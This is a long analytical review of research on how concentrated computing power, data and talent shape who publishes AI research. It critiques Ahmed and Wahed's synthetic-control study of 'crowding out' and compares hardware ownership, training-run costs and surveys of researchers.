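| All firms except the ten largest technology firms | not given | +19.9 | not given |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 66.9 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35.4 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
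| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32.1 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20.0 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22.2 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Large technology firms account for most of the companies' gain. Other very large companies, such as banks, carmakers and oil producers, had no gain that the method could detect. Without Apple, Samsung, Microsoft, Google, Intel, IBM, Facebook, Tencent, Foxconn and Oracle, the gain for all firms falls by more than half but doesn't vanish. The remaining firms include Amazon, Alibaba and Huawei.

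Ahmed and Wahed call the gain of 44.5 papers large because these firms average only 23 papers per conference per year. But that average covers all 57 conferences over twenty years, including many small ones outside AI, so the comparison does not mean that the firms' output at AI conferences tripled. The gain of 44.5 is also an average. The effect was small until 2014, became much larger from 2016, and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019.

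Among universities, the top 50 gained nearly as much as the large technology firms. Universities ranked 201 to 300 lost 14.3 papers, according to the study's table. This matches the introduction, but one passage in the text gives the loss as 8. The 14.3 estimate is quite uncertain, with a range of roughly 4 to 24 papers.

Ahmed and Wahed write that the divergence grows with the distance in rank, but the table doesn't quite support this. Universities ranked 301 to 500 lost less than half as much as those ranked 201 to 300, even though there are twice as many of them and the two groups had published similar numbers of papers overall. If a lack of equipment were the whole explanation, the lowest-ranked group would presumably have lost the most, though it may have had less AI research to lose.

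Success in AI could have raised a university's position by 2018, so Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis with the 2011 QS ranking. The top 50 gained 36.9 papers and the 201–300 group lost 13.9. With the 2018 *US News & World Report* ranking, the top 50 gained 19.0 and the 201–300 group lost 14.9. The loss for the 201–300 group is therefore consistent, while the size of the top 50's gain depends heavily on the ranking used.

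### Joint papers

Most of the companies' gain came from work with universities. Firms alone published 8.2 more papers per conference per year than predicted, while firms working with universities published 41.4 more. Of those additional joint papers, 26.2 had an author from a top-50 university, 8.0 from a university ranked 51 to 100, and 4.1 from one ranked 301 to 500. Large technology firms accounted for most of the joint work with the top 50.

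Ahmed and Wahed suggest that the firms and the elite universities each had what the other lacked. The firms owned processors and private datasets, while the universities had scientists who knew how to train deep networks. About 26 of the 40 extra papers from top-50 universities also had a company author, so the universities' success was partly the firms'. Lower-ranked universities also wrote more papers with firms, so the 301–500 group's shortfall came entirely from papers written without them. Counting only those papers, the shortfall was closer to ten per conference than to six.

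Fractional counting roughly halves the effects for large technology firms and top-50 universities, and turns the result for universities ranked 51 to 200 from no clear change into a loss. Researchers at these universities still appeared on AI papers, but they made up a smaller share of each author list or appeared on a smaller share of the papers.

### Placebo tests and the limits of the method

A method this flexible might find effects where there are none, so Ahmed and Wahed tested it on two software engineering conferences, ICSE and FSE, as if the event had affected them. They found no effect on large technology firms' papers there, and they report similar results for other fields outside AI. When they set the event in 2009 instead, they found no significant change between 2009 and 2012 (p = 0.342). Moving the date by two or four years gave similar results, as did using a different estimator,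 matrix completion.

These tests make it unlikely that the shift was an artifact of the method or that it began well before 2012. They can't show which consequence of deep learning caused the shift, because every consequence appeared after 2012 and mainly in AI.

Xu also warned against using the method with fewer than ten periods before the event or fewer than 40 controls. The study has 47 controls, and yearly conferences have twelve years of earlier data. But ECCV, ICCV and, at the time, IJCAI met every second year, so each has only about six earlier observations, the minimum that Ahmed and Wahed accepted. With so little data, the method's estimates of how these conferences respond to the common factors may be inaccurate.

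Extrapolation is another risk. If the AI conferences responded to common factors in ways that no control did, the original synthetic control method would fail visibly, whereas Xu's would still produce a prediction. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) also notes that Xu's method does not limit extrapolation. Xu recommends plotting the loadings of treated and control cases to see whether they overlap. Ahmed and Wahed show that predicted and actual numbers match well before 2012, which is reassuring, but they do not include that plot.

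### Whether compute was the cause

The ImageNet result surprised nearly everyone, so firms could not have expanded their AI research in anticipation of it. That makes 2012 a good date for a natural experiment on deep learning. It would be a natural experiment on compute only if the result had affected conference authorship through compute alone, and the result plainly had other effects. Companies saw a product in deep learning, bought start-ups and recruited professors. Private collections of photographs, speech and text became more valuable. Each of these changes would have raised large firms' output at AI conferences even if every university had owned as many processors as Google.

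Ahmed and Wahed accept that talent and data matter, and in places they say only that compute explains the divergence "in part". In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that access to computing power drives it. They offer several pieces of evidence.

The estimated effect on large technology firms grew in step with the scale of GPU training, as one would expect if compute were the cause, but salaries and corporate investment in AI rose over the same years. A later study suggests that 2012 was less of a turning point for computer science as a whole. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers and found that attention began to concentrate on fewer topics only in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They measured the spread of topics, not organisations, so their result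 is compatible with Ahmed and Wahed's, but it fits a slow build-up better than a sudden shock.

Ahmed and Wahed also take the contrast between technology firms and other large companies as a sign that compute matters, since technology firms have more of it. But the contrast has another reading, because a bank or an oil company could easily have afforded a few hundred GPUs in 2015. Such companies lacked a reason to publish AI research and people able to do it.

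Ahmed and Wahed then tested whether OpenAI's estimate of the compute used by each year's best-known models was associated with the number of papers each group published at AI conferences after 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in compute was associated with 29 more papers a year per conference for firms and 4 more for top-50 universities. The association was negative for universities ranked below 100.

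This test is weak because it uses one compute figure per year for every organisation, so it cannot distinguish a university with a thousand GPUs from one with none. The figure also rises steeply over time, as did much else in AI. In the paper's summary statistics, 2019 alone accounts for about 85 per cent of the twenty-year total, so the result depends largely on how 2019 differed from the years before it.

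The last piece of evidence is a text analysis. Ahmed and Wahed picked out deep learning papers at the ten AI conferences with a long list of keywords, including "convolutional network", "GPU" and "PyTorch". The firms' share of these papers rose steadily and then faster after 2012. They then compared the abstracts of papers at AAAI from 2012 to 2018 by large technology firms, top-50 universities and universities ranked 301 to 500. For each term they calculated

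TF-IDF = (uses of the term ÷ all terms in the abstract) × log(number of abstracts ÷ number of abstracts containing the term)

A word that appears in every abstract scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, while a word that appears often in a few abstracts scores highly. Adding up the scores for each group shows which terms are characteristic of it.

All of these groups wrote about beating the state of the art. The firms scored highest on terms such as "deep learning" and "recurrent neural network", and both the firms and the top-50 universities scored higher on "GPU" than the lower-ranked universities. The lower-ranked universities scored higher on older techniques such as support vector machines and Bayesian methods, and on "computational cost" and "computational complexity". Papers at NeurIPS showed a similar pattern.

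This shows that the groups worked on different things and that the lower-ranked universities did less of the work that needs GPUs, but it does not show why. A department may stay with support vector machines because it has no GPUs, because nobody there has trained a deep network, or because its professors think the older methods suit their problems better. An abstract may mention computing requirements because the paper presents a more efficient algorithm, not because the researchers were short of computing power.

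In *The exclusionary costs of large-scale computing*, Liu and Sakha looked at hardware more directly by searching more than 15,000 papers from three AI conferences for the word "GPU". The share of NeurIPS papers that mentioned it rose from under 5 per cent in 2011 to over 30 per cent in 2020. Reliance on GPUs had clearly grown, though part of the increase may be due to researchers describing their equipment more often. Liu and Sakha did not break the figures down by institution, so the count doesn't show which institutions lacked GPUs.

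In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States and got a different answer from Ahmed and Wahed's. The respondents had abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. But most of the people invited had published at a leading AI venue since 2016 or held an AI job in industry, so the survey was unlikely to reach anyone whom a lack of compute had already pushed out of the field.

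### Movement between conferences

The method also assumes that the event did not affect the control conferences. *Theory for identification and Inference with Synthetic Controls* (2021) calls this the assumption of no interference. If deep learning leads a Microsoft researcher to write a paper for KDD instead of a database conference, the AI conference gains a paper and the control loses one. The calculation then counts the change twice, because the change raises KDD's actual number of papers and lowers its predicted number.

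Lu and colleagues assigned 3.7 million authors to AI, systems or theory according to what they mostly published each year. Of 918,862 changes of field, 53.8 per cent were moves into AI, and AI gained more people than it lost in every year they studied. Mid-career researchers with good publication records were the most likely to move. The figures cover researchers at both universities and firms, so they don't show how much of the movement came from company laboratories.

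Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that this problem may have inflated the firms' effect in later years. They reply that companies in general have been publishing less and release research only when it benefits them, so growth in AI papers goes against the trend. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company that is cutting back on publishing elsewhere is the kind that would shift its remaining effort to AI. Their charts are a better defence, since they show that firms' share of papers stayed roughly level at most control conferences after 2012. That would be surprising if company researchers had been leaving those conferences in large numbers.

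An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because deep learning spread to the control conferences. In *Neural Models for Information Retrieval*, the Microsoft researchers Mitra and Craswell (2017) examined paper titles at SIGIR, the main conference on search engines and one of the 47 controls, and found a clear rise in papers on neural networks. The controls also include conferences on robotics and graphics, where researchers adopted deep learning too. If firms published more at these conferences for the same reason as at AI conferences, the predicted numbers are too high and the estimated effect is too small. It is hard to tell which error is larger.

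### What crowding out means

Ahmed and Wahed found that lower-ranked universities published fewer AI papers than predicted, and the prediction depends on how large the AI conferences became. This doesn't show that these universities published fewer papers than before, although the term "crowding out" suggests it.

The equation controls for the actual number of papers at each conference. For every 100 additional papers, it predicts about 13 with an author from a university ranked 201 to 300. If an AI conference accepted 500 more papers in a year than it used to, the equation would predict 63 more from this group, other things being equal. If the group published only 49 more, the equation would show a loss of 14, even though the group's output had risen. AI conferences grew quickly after 2012, so a negative effect is compatible with rising output. Ahmed and Wahed themselves observe that most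 groups other than firms kept a fairly stable share of deep learning papers, which means they published more of them as the total grew.

Deep learning was also one of the reasons these conferences grew. The calculation holds their size at its actual level, so it shows who filled the larger programmes. It doesn't estimate how many papers a middle-ranking university would have published without deep learning, when the conferences would have been smaller.

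Under fractional counting, the credits at a conference add up to its number of papers, so if the size is fixed, one group can gain only what others lose. Firms and top-50 universities together gained about 44 papers, and the four lower-ranked groups lost about 31. The remaining 13 presumably came from unranked universities, government laboratories and other organisations. The study's contribution is to show that the losses fell mostly on universities outside the top 50.

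It is also uncertain whether the firms' papers took places that lower-ranked universities would otherwise have had, since conferences can accept more papers when they receive more good ones. Rejection records would help settle this, but the data contain only accepted papers, and only from prestigious conferences. Ahmed and Wahed admit this limitation and answer that the field sets its agenda at the top venues. That is a reason to care about those venues, but a university that moved its work to journals or smaller conferences would look the same in these data as one that gave up AI research.

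Even if universities outside the top ranks lost ground without publishing less, AI would still differ from science in general, where the largest universities had been losing their lead. Halffman and Leydesdorff's *Is Inequality Among Universities Increasing?* (2010) found that the 50 largest universities' share of the world's scientific papers fell from 34.4 per cent in 1990 to 30.3 per cent in 2007. AI also appears unusually concentrated by country. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) found that inequality between countries in AI and supercomputing publications rose sharply over the past decade, while inequality in other fields stayed level or fell slightly.

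De-democratisation is a broader claim than crowding out. Ahmed and Wahed borrow a definition of democratising AI as "making it possible for everyone to create artificial intelligence systems", and authorship at ten selective conferences is only a small part of that. Free software and open-weight models could let far more people build AI systems while fewer kinds of organisation wrote the leading papers. The term fits the production of new research better, and others have adopted it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), an analysis of human rights in the European Union, cites the term in arguing that research groups without industrial computing power may be unable to check firms' claims about their most advanced systems.

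### Historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions

Ahmed and Wahed worry partly that a narrower set of organisations will bring fewer perspectives to AI, and so overlook harms to minorities. Ahmed told Axios, for *Inequality grows in AI research* (2020), that "we're seeing less diversity over time". Their paper doesn't measure authors' race or sex. It relies on other studies to show that large firms and elite universities are less diverse, and adds its own count for two kinds of American institution.

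Of 55 historically Black colleges and universities, 24 had at least one paper at the ten AI conferences between 2000 and 2019. Together they had 260 papers, 157 of them from South Carolina State University. That number is high for a small institution and may partly reflect papers from the much larger University of South Carolina that were matched to the wrong name. Of 278 Hispanic-serving institutions, not counting community colleges, 49 had published at these conferences, and together they had 2,913 papers. Microsoft had 3,302, more than both groups of institutions combined.

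Deep learning does not appear to have caused this gap. The estimated effect on historically Black institutions after 2012 was −0.6 papers per conference per year, which is not statistically significant. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that these institutions had published so little AI research before then that their output could hardly fall. If so, returning to the conditions of 2011 would do little for them.

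### The case for a national research cloud

Ahmed and Wahed present their results as the first concrete evidence that governments may need to reduce the compute divide. They support a proposal by Stanford computer scientists for a "national research cloud" that would give academics affordable access to computing power, and argue that governments should release more public data for training and testing models. They also worry that high entry costs could protect large firms from competition by start-ups.

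How strongly the results support the proposal depends on what caused the shift. A public cloud would directly help lower-ranked universities if they fell behind for lack of processors, but it would help much less if they fell behind because firms and elite universities had hired the people who understood deep learning. Gelles and colleagues warn that subsidising compute without addressing talent and data could even worsen inequality. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found only a modest link between how many GPUs researchers had and how often others cited their work, although the link with total processing speed was stronger.

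Liu and Sakha have a different objection to the remedy. They fear that widening access to GPUs would reinforce the field's dependence on expensive hardware, and they would rather ask first what AI research is for. They credit the research cloud with lowering barriers and do not oppose it. But their argument raises the possibility of rewarding research that needs less compute, which Ahmed and Wahed leave out.

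American researchers could already apply for time on national computing systems. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the country's most research-intensive universities supplied about 71 per cent of the users between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A public cloud that allocated its processors in the same way would mostly serve these universities, and would do much less for those that Ahmed and Wahed found losing ground.

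## Computing power and data: what has been measured and what researchers say they lack

Ahmed and Wahed inferred unequal access to compute from who published at conferences. Other researchers have studied it more directly, by measuring the money, hardware and data that companies and universities have or by asking scientists what limits their work. Companies have so much more hardware that no ordinary university group could train a model like the leading ones, but many researchers name a shortage of colleagues or data before a shortage of compute.

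### Spending, model size and records up to 2021

In 2023, Ahmed and Wahed published another article on the subject in *Science*, with Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They reported that companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019.

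This comparison exaggerates the gap, because it sets a worldwide total against two public budgets, and companies spend much of their AI money on products rather than research. In Europe alone, the private share of AI investment was estimated at 67 per cent. That is not so far from pharmaceutical research, where, according to the same article, private and public or charitable money have each paid for roughly half in recent decades.

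Few developers reported how much compute their models used, so Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson used the number of parameters as a stand-in. In 2021, the average industry image-classification model had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic one. Larger models generally need more compute, but a few very large models can raise the average, and the comparison covers only image classification.

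Their figures from Canada are better evidence of a shortage, because academics there apply for time on a national computing platform. Demand for its GPUs had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could recently meet only a fifth of that demand. Some applicants may ask for more than they need because they expect a cut, but that would hardly explain a shortfall of four-fifths.

The article also tracked results:

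| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Industry's share of the ten largest AI models (three-year average) | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, held the record on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Industry's share of the largest models rose much faster than its share of papers. This is what one would expect if compute were the main obstacle, because most papers need far less of it than a record-sized model does. The benchmark figures count models built jointly by universities and companies as industry's, so they overstate how far universities had dropped out. Some changes were still abrupt. In sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text), universities held the record 77 per cent of the time until 2017, but from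 2020 no university held it without a company partner.

### What academics study and what they can check

Thompson also co-wrote a second study, on how the gap affects academic work. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models, excluding those notable only because many people used them. It classed a model as large-scale if it was in the top quarter of its contemporaries by training compute. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company staff were building 81 per cent.

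The gap was widest among self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled text or images by predicting missing parts. The largest from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but still used less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the largest industry model. Chinese research organisations, some with generous state support, produced many of the large models from outside industry, so the gap may be narrower in China.

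The gap in computing power is smaller among ordinary conference papers. In NeurIPS 2021 papers, teams with a company author reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Roughly 30 per cent of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, but some had no more computing power than a typical university group.

Besiroglu and colleagues next looked for signs that academics were leaving topics that demand heavy computing. They counted words such as "GPU", "trillion" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, covering the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. When the use of such words rose by 10 per cent in a subfield, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73 per cent. In language modelling, it fell by 2.76 per cent.

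The word list is loose because it also includes "size", "days" and "costs", although the result held when the researchers varied the list. A harder problem is that companies may have entered fields such as machine translation because they could sell the product, and brought their computing habits with them. The academics' share would then fall even if no academic had left. Academics were also using more compute themselves. Compute-related words grew by 17.8 per cent in their abstracts and by 33 per cent in industry's.

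Many academics have responded by studying models that companies release. The number of NeurIPS papers on Google's BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, or about 3 per cent of that year's papers. This is how Merton and Nelson hoped the research commons would work. It also gives companies some influence over what others study, because they choose which models to release.

Besiroglu and colleagues stress most the concern that AI models will get less academic scrutiny. Academics don't sell the models they test, and they have a professional interest in publishing flaws that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Companies have reasons to find faults in their own products, but customers and regulators understand AI risks poorly, which weakens the pressure on companies to do so. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson add that some abilities and faults, such as toxic language, appear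 or grow only in large models, so a laboratory limited to small models would miss them.

Code sharing is a partial test of how open academic and company teams are. In a sample of NeurIPS papers, Besiroglu and colleagues found 94 that presented new models. Of the all-academic teams, 81 per cent released their code, compared with an estimate of about 49 per cent for all-company teams. With only 94 papers, the size of that difference is quite uncertain.

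The compute needed to study a model depends on the question. Anyone who can query a model can document its errors, and anyone with its weights and a few good GPUs can examine its inner workings, unless the model is very large. To find out why a model behaves as it does, researchers often have to train several versions that differ in one respect. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text. Researchers first credited its success to its training objective, a formula that rewards the model for matching each picture with its own caption. Controlled experiments indicated that the objective deserved less of the credit, but only about three years after CLIP's release. Khandelwal and colleagues think university laboratories are the natural place for such work, but that many skip it because of the cost.

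### Who owns the chips and who uses them

These studies end before the construction boom that followed ChatGPT. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 large AI systems. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, a government computer at Oak Ridge with about 27,600 AI chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built with 200,000 newer chips at an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit. Companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, and the public sector's fell below 20 per cent. The performance of the fastest company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the fastest public ones 1.9-fold, so the gap has been widening.

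The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Google, for example, publishes little about where it installs its own chips. Governments tend to announce their supercomputers, so the true public share is probably lower than in the dataset.

More recent estimates start from chip sales instead, and convert all chips into equivalents of the H100, a GPU that Nvidia makes for data centres. Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned a combined 71 per cent of the total at that point, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share of the world's capacity at about a quarter, and that of all Chinese companies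 together at just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own huge numbers but use many of them for other things, such as choosing advertisements or serving cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and running their products:

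| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Likely range (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five frontier labs together had less than half of the world's working AI chips. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and many other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry overall, and if they continued at that pace, they could take most of the world's supply within about five years.

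The five companies that own most of the chips are therefore not quite the same as those that train the best-known models, and an organisation can lead the field without owning any hardware if it can afford to rent it. Universities could in principle rent from the same suppliers, but they have far less money. In 2024, a respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned Switzerland's plan to give all its universities shared use of 10,000 H100s. That was ambitious for academia, but OpenAI was using about 170 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

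### What a training run costs

Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, is about the largest that a well-equipped university group might train from scratch. Its developers used 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of the same training on smaller machines. They estimated from these that four A100s (an older Nvidia data-centre GPU) would need 41 days with ordinary settings, or 18 with a careful choice of free software and memory-saving methods.

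A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000. If a laboratory used it constantly for five years, 18 days would account for

$85,000 × 18 ÷ 1,825 ≈ $840

before electricity and staff. Renting costs more. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving an eight-A100 machine from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, which works out at $1.86 per GPU-hour. The run takes 4 × 18 × 24 = 1,728 GPU-hours, or about $3,200. Neither sum is large for a research grant, but few groups can buy only the hours they need at these rates. They have to find $85,000 first, or sign a long contract.

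Estimating what a leading laboratory pays per chip-hour requires combining several sources. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.9 billion chip-hours over the year, and OpenAI paid about $2 per chip-hour.

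The size of a run comes from Anthropic. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far fewer, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relates. Colossus could in theory perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second with 200,000 chips, or 10¹⁵ per chip. A run at McCandlish's upper limit would therefore take

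10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 28 million chip-hours

if the chips always worked at full speed. In practice they don't. Assuming that they manage between a third and a half of it, the run takes 56 to 83 million chip-hours and costs roughly $110 million to $170 million. That is at least 35,000 times the rental price of the university run.

Four A100 chips running at their theoretical maximum speed would need more than 2,500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's entire fleet of chips in late 2025 could do it in about 16 hours, if the company switched off its products and could link all the chips together.

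The cost of one training run also excludes most of what a laboratory spends on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, which would be some $8 billion. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A university group that obtained $150 million could pay for a final training run but not for the experiments that lead up to it.

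### Data that money or users provide

Companies with many users collect data as a by-product of their business, such as records of what people click, watch and buy. Meta trains its recommendation systems on such records, and by outside estimates these systems used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025. An academic who wants to study recommendation at that scale needs the company's records as well as its machines. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson cite WhatsApp, whose users sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, but this is a weaker example because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them.

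Language models have relied more on text from the open web, which universities can also collect. Leading developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and some researchers say that the supply of good human writing is already exhausted. Epoch AI projections quoted by Stanford HAI suggest that it will run out between 2026 and 2032, depending on the assumptions. The web is also filling with machine-written text. One analysis found that since January 2025, AI has generated more than half of newly published online content.

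AI-generated text is a poor replacement for real data in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of general data. Mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the resulting models do no better than those trained on real data alone. Generated text works better in later stages, when developers teach a model particular skills.

Firms have responded by buying access to data. In May 2025 the *New York Times* licensed its content to Amazon for training, and by the middle of that year Meta was reportedly talking to other news organisations. Drug companies such as Bristol Myers Squibb have also looked for proprietary data. Stanford HAI describes the volume of openly available training data as declining. If that continues, part of the record of public life that any researcher could once download will be open mainly to organisations that can pay. Unlike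 a GPU, licensed data will not become available to a university later at a lower price unless the publisher agrees to sell it.

Some recent work, however, suggests that careful selection can make up for a smaller volume of data. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, trained Olmo 3 on far less text than its main rivals used, after removing duplicates and low-quality pages. Stanford HAI calls a version with 32 billion parameters comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has about 90 times as many. That description is generous, since Olmo 3 scored 78.1 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and Grok 4 scored 92.7.

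### What researchers say they lack

Gelles and colleagues surveyed AI researchers to find out whether they see compute as their main problem. They compiled a list of about 27,000 authors at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added about 3,900 people in industry found through LinkedIn. Most of the responses came in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, so if they wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than one person in fifty took part. Of those who completed the survey, two-thirds worked in universities, 29 per cent in companies and most of the rest in government.

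The survey had 30 to 35 multiple-choice questions and one open question. Respondents thought of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, against 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If their current project's budget doubled, 52 per cent would spend the extra money first on researchers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

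A lack of compute ranked behind a lack of data or colleagues as a reason for dropping a project, and 43 per cent of the researchers surveyed had never turned one down for that reason. But 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised projects in the previous two years because they had too little compute. A shortage of compute seems to have shrunk projects more often than it ended them.

The GPU-hours that university and company researchers reported for their most demanding projects did not differ significantly, and the two groups were about equally worried about the next decade. However, an hour on one GPU may equal several on another. By Khandelwal and colleagues' figures, an A100 does more than four times as many operations a second as an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU common in universities. The academics were also more likely to report that their needs had grown faster than their access.

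The respondents who used the most compute were the most concerned about getting enough of it, and the heaviest users in universities were the most concerned of all. Gelles and colleagues suggest that some people choose work that needs large machines while others choose work that doesn't. One respondent said they deliberately picked projects that a lack of compute would not block, and that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas".

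In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues ran a smaller survey with narrower questions, which they circulated by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions around the world replied, most of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and those with better access could use them for weeks. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for cloud computing. For 41 per cent, the university's cluster could not spread one job over several machines, which rules out larger models however many GPUs the cluster has. Some waited two or three days for a free GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

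Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their university's machines at three or less out of five. Three is the midpoint, so some of them may not have been dissatisfied, but most respondents also wanted to run more expensive experiments and would have done so with better hardware. Only 17 per cent were training models from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Most used their GPUs to adapt or run existing models or to train small ones. People who feel short of compute have more reason to fill in a survey about it, so the sample probably overrepresents dissatisfied researchers.

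The two surveys are more compatible than they seem. Gelles and colleagues asked mainly about projects that people had chosen, while Khandelwal and colleagues asked what people would do with more compute. Someone who decided years ago that training language models was impossible will not list compute as an obstacle to a current project on medical scheduling, and may not even think of the abandoned idea as a loss. Surveys of current work therefore tend to understate a constraint that has already shaped what people do. Asking researchers what they want can overstate the constraint, since someone who wishes for a larger machine would not necessarily use it well.

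Hardware counts have a different weakness. They show how many chips OpenAI has, but not whether a specialist in probability theory needs any. The Canadian applications lie between the two, because the applicants had real projects and had taken the trouble to apply. The evidence suggests that a lack of compute severely limits some kinds of research, above all training large models and running the controlled experiments that explain them, but matters much less to a great deal of other AI research. How much the field loses depends on how important the limited research is. It was easier in 2022 than it has been since to regard large language models as one specialism among many.

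### Better algorithms and the compute needed to find them

Respondents to Gelles and colleagues' survey expected compute to matter less in future. Fifty-nine per cent strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, and 31 per cent that better algorithms had. For the next decade, 40 per cent strongly agreed that more compute would drive progress, and 53 per cent that better algorithms would.

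Some evidence from inside a leading company now supports them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do, and that compute remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As 机器之心 reports his argument, a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, but would still need vast compute for experiments, for generating synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Anthropic maintains thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models practise. These environments are another private input, part data and part software, and hardly appear in older comparisons of companies with universities.

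At first this sounds like good news for universities, which have always competed on ideas. It is less so if finding a better algorithm itself takes a great deal of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as a matter of trying ideas and seeing which ones work, so that researchers without compute cannot learn which of their ideas are good. He uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

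rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, doubling a team without giving it more chips multiplies its progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. A company with ten times a university group's labour and a thousand times its compute would progress 10^0.55 × 1,000^0.45 ≈ 79 times as fast. The 79 is only an illustration, because the exponents are a modelling choice and the company is hypothetical. In this formula, a shortage of either input makes the other less productive.

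Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or even harm in small training runs but help more and more as runs grow. A university group might test such an idea, see no gain and drop it. The best-known case is less discouraging. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it largely replaced for language. Using the transformer was equivalent to giving the LSTM about six times as much compute at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as much at 10¹⁷. A single A100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations in a few seconds, so a small laboratory could have noticed the advantage, even if it could not have found out how large it would become.

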